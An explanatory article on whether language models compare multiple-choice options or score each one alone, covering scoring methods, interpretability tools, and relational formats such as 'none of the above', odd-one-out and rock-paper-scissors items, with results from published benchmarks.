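# Do Language Models Compare Multiple-Choice Options or Score Each One Alone? What Relational Question Formats Show

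## How does a language model take a multiple-choice test?

In a multiple-choice test, the test taker picks the answer to each question from a short list. Marking is quick and leaves little room for argument, which helped make the format a standard way to measure large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have given them multiple-choice tests in school science, medicine and everyday common sense, and more recently in subjects where a high score is worrying, such as the chemistry behind chemical weapons.

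A language model's score on a multiple-choice test shows how often it picked the right option, but not how it chose. The model may rate each option separately and pick the one with the highest rating, or it may compare the options with one another. Both methods give the same answer on many questions, so telling them apart requires careful test design and some knowledge of how these models process text.

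### The parts of an item

An item is a test question together with its answer options. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) uses the item "Which option best describes a renewable energy source?", with the options coal (A), oil (B), solar (C) and natural gas (D). Solar is correct, and the other three are distractors, the usual testing term for wrong options. The letters are only labels, so a test maker could move solar to A without changing what the item is about.

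The wrong options affect what a question measures. Someone who has never heard of solar power, but knows that coal, oil and gas are fossil fuels, can rule those out and answer correctly. *Mask and Cloze* (2022), a paper on generating language exercises automatically, notes that human test takers tend to work by elimination, and that multiple-choice tests therefore have a reputation for requiring limited language ability.

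### Reading from left to right

Most language models that generate text are decoder-only transformers. A model of this kind first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Different models split text differently. The open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises step by step. The list at one token position after one layer is called an internal state, or activation. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and each of its internal states has 4,096 numbers.

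Two kinds of component do the revising. A feed-forward network transforms the state at each position separately. Attention heads, of which a layer usually has many working in parallel, bring in information from other positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write what one head adds at position *i* as

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W$$

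where $x_j$ is the state at position *j* coming out of the previous layer, $W$ is a matrix of numbers learned in training, and $a_{i,j}$ is the weight the head puts on position *j*. For multiple-choice tests the important part is the condition under the sum. A position draws on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. The same limit holds in every layer, so adding layers does not let information travel backwards.

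If the prompt gives the energy question first and then the options in order, the state at the end of option B can reflect the question, coal and oil, but not solar or natural gas. Replacing natural gas with wind gives the item two correct answers but does not change the states at the end of coal, oil and solar. If the question comes after the options, the state at the end of an option cannot reflect the question either.

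The model therefore processes coal without access to any other option, and natural gas with access to the other three. It can compare coal with solar only at solar or later. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) draws the same conclusion about a running record of the "winner so far", which the model can store only after the option it marks. Only the last position in the prompt has access to everything, so it is an obvious place to compare all four options, though the architecture does not guarantee that a comparison happens there.

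The model converts the final layer's state at that last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token, which is where the answer appears. To produce a longer reply, the model adds the chosen token to its input and runs again for each new token.

### Three ways to administer the item

An evaluator can put the same item to a model in quite different ways. Cloze scoring takes its name from the cloze test, a fill-in-the-blank exercise that Taylor invented in the early 1950s. The prompt contains the question and no options. The evaluator appends "coal" and computes how probable the model finds that text, then starts afresh with "oil", and so on. For a question *q* and an option made up of tokens $o_1$ to $o_n$, a common version of the score is

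$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(o_k \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{k-1})$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by *n* corrects for length, since a longer text such as "natural gas" tends to be less probable than a short one because it contains more tokens. Other evaluators divide by the number of characters or bytes, or correct for how probable the option's text is without the question. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, give an example question where the choice of correction changes the model's answer. They also point out a more basic problem, which is that the score mixes how likely a text is to be the right answer with how likely it is as a piece of English. For example, a line from *Macbeth* may be the right answer but still score badly because its wording is rare.

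Cloze scoring became established with the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, according to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models. It can be a poor fit for questions that people wrote for human test-takers. The energy question, for example, refers to "which option", but the cloze version doesn't list any options.

Joint presentation puts all the options in one prompt. In its simplest form, the prompt gives the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator checks which of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. This takes one run of the model instead of four, but the model must also connect solar with the letter C. Robinson and colleagues named this ability symbol binding, and in 2022 some models were bad at it. When they gave GPT-3 an item with pizza as the first option and French beans as the last, the most probable letter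 was A. When they reversed the order, it was still A, which now stood for French beans. Related models with further training on code or on human feedback were far more consistent. A wrong letter can therefore result from failed binding as well as from missing knowledge.

The remaining method also presents the options jointly, but lets the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Every token of that reasoning comes after all four options and becomes part of the input for later tokens. The model can write down a comparison, such as that coal, oil and natural gas are all fossil fuels, and use it when producing the letter. Written answers need some interpretation. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model from Meta, mentions that two models occasionally gave badly formatted multiple-choice answers, and that the evaluators used another language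 model to extract the choice.

Evaluators choose a method partly based on the model. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models, which are trained only to continue text, and asks for written answers from models trained to follow instructions. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust under variation* (Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on the same items with several methods and found that the results depended on the method.

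### Two strategies

With independent scoring, a model gives each option a value that does not depend on the other options. Solar gets the same value whether the other options are coal and oil or wind and tidal power. A decision rule then turns the values into an answer, typically by taking the highest. With comparison, an option's value depends on which other options are present, so fossil fuels might raise solar's value and wind might lower it. Picking the highest of four independent values is not comparison in this sense, because it does not change any option's value.

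Cloze scoring forces the model to score each option alone. When it scores solar, coal is not in the prompt and so cannot influence the result. With joint presentation, the model can either compare the options or score each one alone. Robinson and colleagues count the ability to compare options explicitly as an advantage of this format, but models may not use it. A model could give each option a value as it reads it, and at the end only look up the letter of the best one. It could also mix the strategies, for instance by judging most options alone and comparing only when two of them look good.

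### Probes and patching

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can look for evidence of either strategy. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from those states. To test whether a model represents options as right or wrong while processing them, researchers might run it on a thousand items, save the state *h* at the end of every option, and label each state by whether the option was correct. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that $w \cdot h + b$ is high for correct options and low for distractors. If the probe also separates the two on items it was not trained on, the states contain information about correctness in an easily readable form.

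Information that a probe finds in a model's internal state may still play no part in the model's answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a state can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property of interest. For example, if the correct options in a test happen to be longer, a probe for correctness might be detecting length.

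There can be a wide gap between what a probe can read from a model's states and what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers to close brackets in strings such as ([{}]). A probe could estimate how deeply nested a position was, with a correlation of about 0.67 in the harder versions of the task, yet erasing that information from the states left accuracy unchanged. Blocking the attention link from the closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by about one. These models had only two layers and one attention head each, so the results don't show how common such gaps are in large models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) report a gap in a larger model,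 Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The features most closely aligned with a probe for truthfulness overlapped by only about 12% with the features that drove the model's output.

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses an internal state, by copying that state from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which is easy to apply to the energy item. A researcher runs the original prompt, with solar at C, and saves the state at the end of that option. A second prompt swaps oil and solar, so the correct letter is now B. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the state at the end of option C, which now reads "oil", with the saved state from "solar". If probability moves from B to C, the copied state carries something that later steps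 use to choose the answer. Copying in the opposite direction, from "oil" into the original run, shows whether the original state was necessary for the correct answer. The two results can differ because some models have backup components that compensate when a researcher disturbs the main one, so a state can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary.

The method detects only what differs between the two prompts, so it misses anything they share, such as the fact that both are test questions. Researchers can also combine the two tools by copying only the part of a state that lies along a probe's direction. This tests whether the model uses the information the probe found.

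Both tools require access to the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues note that most methods for tracing mechanisms examine how a model produces a single token. Partly for these reasons, most of this work on multiple-choice questions uses open models of up to about 70 billion parameters that answer immediately with a letter. Wong and colleagues, who studied models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, caution that models may use different strategies when a prompt asks for written reasoning.

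### Why dangerous-capability tests raise the question

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Developers run these evaluations before release, and the results can determine who gets to use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two forms because of how capable it was. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It lifted those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, which it released only to a small number of trusted partners.

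These evaluations regularly include multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark covers hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical use, in which the evaluators gave the model all 408 four-option questions from the chemistry part and took its answers from the probabilities it assigned. According to the report, higher accuracy on such a test does not by itself demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

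Part of the reason is that someone trying to make a weapon isn't given four options that include the right answer. If a model reached its score by ruling out distractors, the score may overstate how much the model could help someone who asks an open question. A model that recognises the correct statement without comparing it with the other options has shown something closer to usable knowledge, although recognising a statement is still easier than producing it. Scores can also be too low, for instance when cloze scoring marks down a correct option because of its unusual wording. A developer may restrict a fairly harmless model because its score is inflated, or release a dangerous one because its score is deflated. An item like the one about renewable energy doesn't help evaluators tell which strategy produced a score, because a model that knows which energy sources are renewable will choose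 solar either way.

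## Which formats can tell the two strategies apart?

An item can separate the two strategies only if independent scoring and comparison would lead to different answers on it. In a relational item, such as "Which of these is the heaviest?" or one that ends in "all of the above", whether an option is correct depends on the other options. Most relational items still can't separate the strategies, because a model can answer them correctly by scoring each option alone and then using the scores in the right way.

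### Values and decision rules

Valuing the options and applying a decision rule are two steps that are easy to run together. With independent scoring, an option's value has the form

$$s(\text{question}, \text{option})$$

and with comparison it has the form

$$s(\text{question}, \text{option}, \text{other options})$$

The decision rule comes afterwards, and under either strategy it can use all the values at once.

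Ai, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Groupwise Multivariate Scoring Functions Using Deep Neural Networks*, made the same distinction for search engines. A univariate scoring function gives a document the same score whatever other results are listed with it. A multivariate function takes in the whole list, so one new document can change every score. Almost all the ranking systems they reviewed used univariate functions, including systems trained on comparisons between documents. The comparisons shaped the scores during training, but the finished system rated each document by itself. A language model could likewise learn from many comparisons and still score each option independently.

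Ai and colleagues also explain why the rest of the list can matter. If a search for a musician's name returns only recent pages, the user may want news or tour dates. If most of the pages are old, the user more likely wants a biography or discography. The other options in a test item can similarly help clarify what the question means.

Three decision rules cover most formats: taking the option with the highest value, accepting every option above a threshold, and counting the options above the threshold. Suppose a model gives solar a value of 0.9 as an answer to the renewable-energy question, and coal, oil and natural gas 0.1 each. Solar has the highest value and is the only option above a threshold of 0.5. If wind replaces oil and gets 0.9, solar and wind tie for the highest value and both pass the threshold, even though the values of solar, coal and natural gas haven't changed.

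An option's "value" means a single number for how good an answer it is. Without that limit, the value could contain the option's full content, the decision rule could do all the evaluation and comparison, and any strategy would count as independent scoring.

A model given all the options together may compare them or score each one alone, although *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) calls this format the "joint" approach and cloze scoring the "separate" one. *Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) describes an earlier system, UniMC, that reads the question and all the options in one pass but uses an attention mask to keep the options from drawing on each other. UniMC therefore receives the options together but scores them without directly comparing them.

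### Formats that need a threshold or a count

An evaluator can turn almost any item into a "none of the above" item by replacing the correct option with that phrase. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) points out that "all of the above" does not work as a replacement, because the remaining options are wrong. Adding it to an ordinary item only creates another distractor.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, first kept only the items that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, which removed most of the influence of position. They then made several variants of these items. One replaced the correct option with "none of the above", and another asked about each option separately as a true-or-false question. Another replaced the correct option with meaningless tokens and told the model that it could reply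 "no answer". They suspected that models pick the least incorrect option without judging the rest to be wrong. In terms of the two steps, such a model picks the option with the highest value and applies no threshold.

In the energy item, coal, oil and natural gas still have values of 0.1 each after solar is removed, so a model that only looks for the highest value among them picks a fossil fuel. A threshold of 0.5 prevents this mistake, as does giving "none of the above" a constant value of 0.5 and then taking the highest value. That constant does not depend on the other options, so independent scoring can solve the item. Comparison alone cannot, because a model that has only the information that coal is a better answer than oil has no reason to reject coal. A correct answer therefore suggests that the model uses some absolute standard, but it does not show whether the model also compares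 the options.

*Surface Form Competition* (2021) noted that scoring options separately is inadequate when answers interact, as with "all of the above". This is true of cloze scoring, where the phrase has no list to refer to. When the options are presented together, a model can handle the phrase without comparing them. If the options are solar, wind, tidal power and "all of the above", the model can judge each energy source to be renewable, count three out of three, and choose the last option. Even two renewable sources would be enough, since an item with one permitted answer cannot have two separate correct ones.

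A model that reads from left to right can do this easily because "all of the above" normally comes last. The states at the earlier options may already contain a judgement of each, which attention heads can then collect. Whether we describe the result as a value for "all of the above" that depends on the other options or as a count over independent values, the answers are the same. A wrong answer is also ambiguous. The model may have misjudged tidal power, or it may have judged every option correctly and chosen solar because its decision rule selects a single option with a high value.

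A model can also answer items of the type "both A and C" by judging each statement alone and choosing the pair if both pass. *MMLU-Pro+* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and Khasahmadi, 2024) added such pairs to an existing test of academic knowledge. One question asks what number multiplied by 4 equals 36, and the options include 9, 36/4 and "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct". The answer 9 is true, and choosing it is wrong only because the pair is available. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe the skill involved as evaluating several statements independently.

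The items also include controls for models that always choose the pair. Both halves of the pair are correct in 3,718 items, one half is wrong in 2,124, and both are wrong in 2,029, so a model that always chose the pair would be right on only 47% of all these items. The controls help to show whether a model judges both halves, but not whether either judgement depends on the other options.

Cloze scoring doesn't show the model the list of options, so "Both A and C" is meaningless, while "Both 9 and 36/4 are correct" is still interpretable because it states the answers it refers to. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Deep Ignorance* when preparing a cloze version of the biology part of WMDP. One of its questions asks why it is hard to distinguish natural epidemics from deliberate attacks, and its last option is "Both A and C". They used OpenAI's o3 model to find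 questions that work only when the options are shown, and excluded 197 of the 1,273 questions.

That figure covers a broader category than relational items, because the instructions to o3 included both options that refer to each other and questions with wording such as "which of the following". The renewable-energy item begins with "Which option best describes", so it would meet the wording criterion even though each of its options is right or wrong regardless of the others.

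Items that ask for every correct option are separable, even though they look more demanding than ordinary ones. A model can answer them by making one yes-or-no judgement per option. Whether solar power is renewable, for example, doesn't depend on whether wind is also in the list. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of the threshold rule for smaller models. They set the cut-off on 100 sample questions and accepted every option whose letter had a probability above it.

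Letter probabilities add up to at most one, so five correct options can average no more than 0.2 each, and a probability threshold that works for two correct options may reject all five. Part of the difficulty of this format seems to come from the decision rule. In one experiment, telling models how many options were correct, without any information about particular options, raised the share of fully correct answers from 33% to 54%.

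### Superlatives and rankings

"Which is the most...?" more plausibly requires comparison. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, uses the question "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" with "puppy" as an option. Puppy is correct when the other options are a chicken and a lizard, but not when they are a horse and an elephant. Borchmann concludes that nobody can answer the question without comparing the puppy's mass with the others.

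The item is relational, but a puppy's weight doesn't depend on which other animals are listed. A model can estimate 5 kilograms for the puppy, 2 for the chicken and 500 for the horse, each without reference to the other options, and then choose the animal with the highest estimate. Only the decision rule uses more than one option, so independent scoring is enough. Borchmann grants that scoring the animals separately can work to some extent. Cloze scoring may still do badly, because the probability of the word "puppy" is not an estimate of mass.

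The same reasoning applies to many other questions. Borchmann had GPT-4o sort the questions in ARC, a collection of school science questions with an easier and a harder part, by whether a person could answer them by considering one option at a time. GPT-4o classified 21% of the easier part and 31% of the harder part as requiring the other options. One question in that group asks which natural event occurs most frequently, which a model can answer by estimating the frequency of each event separately. Another asks what best describes the structure of an atom. GPT-4o's instructions included further examples of this type, such as a question about the best tool for viewing the cells of a leaf, to which a microscope is a good answer whatever the other options are. The percentages therefore overstate how many ARC questions could distinguish the two strategies.

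*LLM-as-Jev* (2026), a paper on using language models to choose from fixed lists of options, makes a similar claim about closest-in-meaning and "none of the above" questions. It reports 76.2% when options are scored alone and 81.4% when they are presented together. But a model can answer both kinds of question by scoring each option alone. It can rate how close each option is to the target, give "none of the above" a fixed score, and choose the highest. The percentages cover a whole benchmark, so they do not show that these two formats caused the gap.

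A ranking question asks for the full order of the options, not just the superlative. A model that has estimated each option's mass only needs to sort the estimates. Most ranking systems work this way, and Ai and colleagues describe the usual approach as scoring every item and sorting by score. A correct ranking is therefore stronger evidence than a correct superlative that the model's values are accurate, but it doesn't show whether those values depend on one another.

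### Odd one out

Independent scoring fails when the right answer requires two options to swap places in the ranking. The question "Which is the odd one out?" can require such a swap. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) tests models on this question with three pictures at a time. The researchers compute a list of numbers for each picture, measure the similarity of every pair, and choose the picture left out of the most similar pair as the odd one out. They compare the result with people's choices in a database of 4.7 million such judgements.

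A single set of options proves little, since a model could simply give unusual objects a high value. Two matched sets are much more informative:

- car, dog, cat, where the answer is car
- car, dog, truck, where the answer is dog

Choosing the option with the highest value gives the right answer in the first set only if car has a higher value than dog, and in the second set only if dog has a higher value than car. No fixed values satisfy both conditions, so independent scoring gets at most one of the two sets right.

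The shared options keep their places, so position can't explain the change. In a left-to-right model, the states at "car" and "dog" are also the same in both prompts, so whatever makes the model choose "dog" in the second set must happen at "truck" or later.

A model could label each option as an animal or a vehicle and then choose the one whose label appears only once. It would process each option alone, but the labels wouldn't measure how good an answer each option is. Whether "vehicle" counts for or against the car depends on the other two labels, so in this sense the model would be comparing the options. Success on both sets shows that the model makes such a comparison at some point, but not that the options influence each other while the model is reading them.

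### Rock, paper, scissors

In an intransitive item, each option beats one rival and loses to another, so there is no overall best. The simplest version asks which of two throws wins a game of rock-paper-scissors. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, which gives three possible pairs. Let $s_R$, $s_P$ and $s_S$ be the values a model gives to rock, paper and scissors. If it takes the higher value each time, then answering all three pairs correctly requires

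$$s_P > s_R, \qquad s_S > s_P, \qquad s_R > s_S$$

The first two conditions together make scissors higher than rock, which contradicts the third. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) shows the same conflict starting from a different pair of rules. Adding up the three margins gives another way to see it:

$$(s_P - s_R) + (s_S - s_P) + (s_R - s_S) = 0$$

Each value is added once and subtracted once, so the three margins sum to zero. Three correct answers would need three positive margins, which cannot sum to zero. Two margins can be positive, for example with rock at 1, paper at 2 and scissors at 3. The model then correctly prefers paper to rock and scissors to paper, but wrongly prefers scissors to rock. Its accuracy over the three pairs is two-thirds, the highest possible with fixed values.

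Choosing randomly, with probabilities based on the options' scores, does not raise the maximum accuracy. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, the chance that one option beats another depends on the difference between their scores. With three options, only two of these differences can be set freely, but there are three pairwise probabilities to match. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general count as $n-1$ free parameters for $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Under this model, average accuracy on rock-paper-scissors stays below two-thirds, and the chance of getting all three pairs right in one round is never higher than the one in eight expected from blind guessing.

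The ceiling assumes that an option has the same value in either position. If its value can vary with position, scoring each option alone can do better. Suppose paper is worth 6 in first place, scissors 4 and rock 2, while in second place rock is worth 5, paper 3 and scissors 1. Choosing the option with the higher value then gives the right answer in five of the six ordered prompts, and fails only when paper comes first and scissors second. No set of values can get all six right, because the six inequalities they would have to satisfy again form a closed loop. A model is unlikely to learn such odd values, but an evaluator who wants to rule them out has to test both orders of each pair and look for accuracy above five-sixths.

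A model that knows the rules but scores each throw alone should consistently get one pair wrong and the other two right. A model that does not know the rules should make less regular mistakes. Asking "Does paper beat rock?" separately checks whether the model knows the rules.

In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the limit on reward models, which rate responses during the training of a language model. They built four sets of preferences that run in a circle, using criteria such as honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Reward models that gave each response a single number were 50.0% to 62.9% accurate, below the two-thirds ceiling. An alternative that gave each response a list of numbers was 100% accurate on all four sets.

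The alternative also processes each response without seeing its rivals. It can still represent a circle because it combines the lists in pairs at the end. In the simplest case, each option gets a direction in a plane, written as an angle $\theta$, and the score for option *i* beating option *j* is

$$s(i \succ j) = \sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

With paper at 0°, rock at 120° and scissors at 240°, each winner is 120° behind the throw it beats. Every winning score is about 0.87, and every losing score is about −0.87. Each throw's direction is fixed, but its score depends on the opponent. A language model could do something similar by storing "paper" and "rock" as it reads and working out the winner at the last position. High accuracy on intransitive items therefore shows that a model compares the options with each other, but not where it does so.

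Rock-paper-scissors has only three pairs, which is little evidence for a conclusion about a model. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) mentions Efron's dice, which could supply more items. The dice carry different numbers, and each die in the circle usually beats the next. With four dice, a model that gives each die a fixed score can still get three of the four neighbouring pairs right, so longer circles make weaker tests.

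Evaluators can also invent new circles. Suppose a product wins if it is better on at least two of three ratings, and three products have the ratings (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third. Evaluators can make any number of such items with new names and ratings, and a model cannot have memorised the results.

### Changing the options, their order or the place of the question

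Independent scoring also makes a prediction about ordinary items, which an evaluator can test by changing the set of options. Suppose a model's probabilities come from applying softmax to fixed values. Then the ratio between two options is

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_B}} = e^{s_A - s_B}$$

and no other option appears in it. With $s_A = 2$ and $s_B = 1$, the model gives A 73% and B 27%. Adding an option C with a value of 2 changes the probabilities to 42% for A, 16% for B and 42% for C. A has lost a lot of probability, but it is still about 2.7 times as likely as B. A drop in an option's probability after the addition of a rival is therefore no evidence of comparison. A change in the ratio would be.

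Choice theorists call the stable ratio independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it follows from Luce's choice axiom. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that people often violate it. In the classic example, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the commuter may still drive half the time and split the other half evenly between the buses, which changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. Adding a clearly inferior option can also shift people's choices between the other options.

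*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) uses a stricter test with Llama 3 models that judge written responses. The models judge responses A, B and C, then A, B and D, and the test is whether their preference between A and B reverses. If the values of A and B are fixed, no rule that favours higher values can produce a reversal, so the test does not depend on softmax. A and B stay in the same order, so a change of position cannot cause the result.

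The researchers also ran a version with the changing option, C or D, placed first. When C or D comes last, a left-to-right model's states at A and B are identical in both prompts, so a reversal has to originate later. When C or D comes first, it can affect how the model processes A and B. These tests can use existing separable items, but only ones on which the model is unsure, because a model that is certain of the right option will rarely change its preference.

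Changing only the order of the options gives weaker evidence. Stekel studied small models in which every position can draw on every other, unlike in most chatbots. When Stekel reordered the options of 3,841 questions, models that read the options jointly changed 12 to 23% of their answers, and a version that scored each option separately changed none. A changed answer could come from comparison or from a preference for a certain position, and an unchanged one fits both strategies, since a good comparison should not depend on order either.

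When the question comes after the options, a left-to-right model cannot use it while reading them. For example, the same list of animals can come before "Which is the heaviest?" in one prompt and "Which is the lightest?" in another. The model's internal states at the options are identical in both prompts, but the right answers differ, so those states cannot mark the right answer. They can still contain each animal's mass, and the model can pick the highest or lowest once it reads the question. Correct answers therefore show that the model chooses after reading the question, but not that it compares the options.

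Moving a combined option is similarly useful. If "All of the options below" comes first, the model has no earlier judgements to combine when it reads that option, but it can still count the correct options at the end.

The table lists what each format requires and what the possible results would show. Only matched odd-one-out sets, intransitive items and swapped options give results that independent scoring cannot explain.

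| Format | What it requires | What success would show | What failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary separable item | A higher value for the correct option | Knowledge, under either strategy | Wrong values or failed symbol binding |
| "None of the above" | A threshold, or a constant value for the phrase | An absolute standard for rejecting options | The model may be picking the least incorrect option |
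| "All of the above" | A judgement of each option and a count | The model combines several judgements | A wrong judgement, or a rule that stops at one correct option |
| "Both A and C" | Two judgements, and a preference for the pair if both pass | The model judges both halves, if half-true pairs serve as controls | A wrong judgement or an unsuitable decision rule |
| Select all that apply | One judgement per option and a threshold | Accurate values and a suitable threshold | Wrong values, or a threshold that admits too many or too few |
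| "Which is the most...?" | An estimate for each option, then the highest | Good estimates, under either strategy | Poor estimates or failed symbol binding |
| Ranking | Estimates accurate enough to sort | Accurate values across the whole list | Poor estimates or an error in sorting |
| Odd one out, in matched sets | A reversal between two options when the third changes | Comparison at some point, if both sets are right | Independent scoring, or a failure to see the similarity |
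| Intransitive pairs, in both orders | Matching each option against its rival | Comparison, if accuracy is above two-thirds (five-sixths if values vary with position) | Independent scoring, if the model knows the rules and one pair is always wrong |
| Swapped third option | Under independent scoring, a stable preference between the other two | A stable preference fits either strategy | A reversal shows comparison |
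| Reordered options | The same answer in every order | A stable answer fits either strategy | Comparison or a preference for certain positions |
| Question after the options | A choice made after reading all the options | The model does not need to mark options as right or wrong while reading them | Possible reliance on judging options as it reads them, or trouble with an unfamiliar layout |

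## How do models handle "all of the above", "none of the above" and "select all that apply"?

A low score on any of these three formats can come from wrong judgements of the options or from an unsuitable decision rule. The most useful experiments therefore hold one fixed and vary the other.

### When "none of the above" is the right answer

Few existing tests use "none of the above" often enough to study it. In MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge with 14,042 four-option questions, about 2.5% of the questions include it. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* therefore created new items from MMLU questions and tested 28 models on them, mostly from 2024. GPT-4o first screened out questions where the phrase would not work. For example, if "a fetus" is removed from the options for a question about the stages of prenatal development, "an embryo" becomes a defensible answer. Human checkers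 agreed with GPT-4o on 72% of a sample of 200 questions, so some flawed items probably remained.

The models reasoned in writing before they answered. They averaged 73.8% on the original items and 35.0% when the phrase replaced the correct option. The paper describes the drop as 30 to 50%, which is true of 20 of the 28 models if the unit is percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 fell 25 points, from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Claude 3 Haiku fell 60 points, from 80.2% to 20.6%.

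Accuracy fell by 18% in college mathematics but by 66% in business ethics. This is probably because a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics question and then look for it in the list, whereas in business ethics it has to evaluate each option, and a wrong option may seem partly right.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same kind of replacement in MMLU and in a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. The 16 models they tested lost between 10% and 92.5% of their original accuracy. On the English version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%, far below chance. The two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, were among the least affected. Llama 2 7B lost only 27.5%, but that is not necessarily a good sign, because its original accuracy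 was 40%, not far above guessing.

Students also score lower when "none of the above" is the correct answer. In an experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, cited in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, their average score fell from 61% to 42%. That is a drop of about a third, compared with about half for the 28 models, although the questions were different. Researchers in educational testing have also long worried about what a correct answer to these questions shows. A student can reach "none of the above" by ruling out the other three options without knowing the right answer, and so can a model.

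### Do models lack a threshold?

Wang and colleagues suspected that models choose the least incorrect option. To test this, they took MMLU items that a model had answered correctly in every option order and turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. GPT-4o marked 95% of the correct options as true, but also 27% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B marked 97% of the correct options and 58% of the wrong ones as true.

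They also looked at items the models had answered incorrectly. When the models could select several options, they included the correct one 79% to 94% of the time, so they had often rated it acceptable but ranked another option higher. Replacing the wrong option they had chosen with meaningless tokens led them to the correct answer in 31% to 58% of cases. Guessing among the three remaining options would give 33%, so at the lower end of that range the models may have been guessing.

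These results fit a model with no threshold, but they also fit a model whose threshold is too lenient. After "none of the above" replaces the correct option, three wrong options remain, and a model that judges each one alone has to reject all three to answer correctly. If it rejects each wrong option with probability *r*, independently of the others, it gets the item right with probability $r^3$. The table applies this formula to the true-or-false results on MMLU and compares the prediction with how often each model chose "none of the above". The models saw no worked examples in either test.

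| Model | Wrong options rejected one at a time | Expected rate of rejecting all three | Chose "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 8% | 18% |
| Llama 2 13B | 53% | 14% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 7% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 59% | 20% | 25% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 69% | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66% | 29% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 39% | 60% |

Six of the seven models did better than the formula predicts. This could be because mistakes cluster on the same items, which leaves more items without any. Independent scoring with an imperfect threshold can therefore explain most of the failures, without assuming that the models ignore the threshold altogether. ChatGPT-3.5 did worse than its separate judgements would suggest, so it may also have had trouble with the format.

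A model can also solve a problem correctly and still choose a wrong option when the right answer isn't listed. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five models 300 school mathematics problems, each with four wrong numbers and the option "Something else". They checked the written solutions by hand. GPT-3.5 solved 80% of the problems correctly but chose "Something else" on only 17%. Llama 3 8B solved 77% and chose it on 19%. Models often chose the listed number closest to their own result.

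GPT-4o had no such trouble and chose "Something else" on 98% of the problems. It solved 93% correctly, but a miscalculated result is usually missing from the list too, so a model can correctly answer "none" after making a mistake that an ordinary item would reveal.

### Is it the phrase, or memory?

Models may have learned from exam questions that "none of the above" is rarely correct. An evaluator can test for such a bias by changing only the wording of that option. The wording does affect accuracy. When Song and colleagues replaced "Something else" with "None of the above", GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same mathematics problems rose from 17% to 32%. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 13% with "Answer not found" and 32% with "None of the above".

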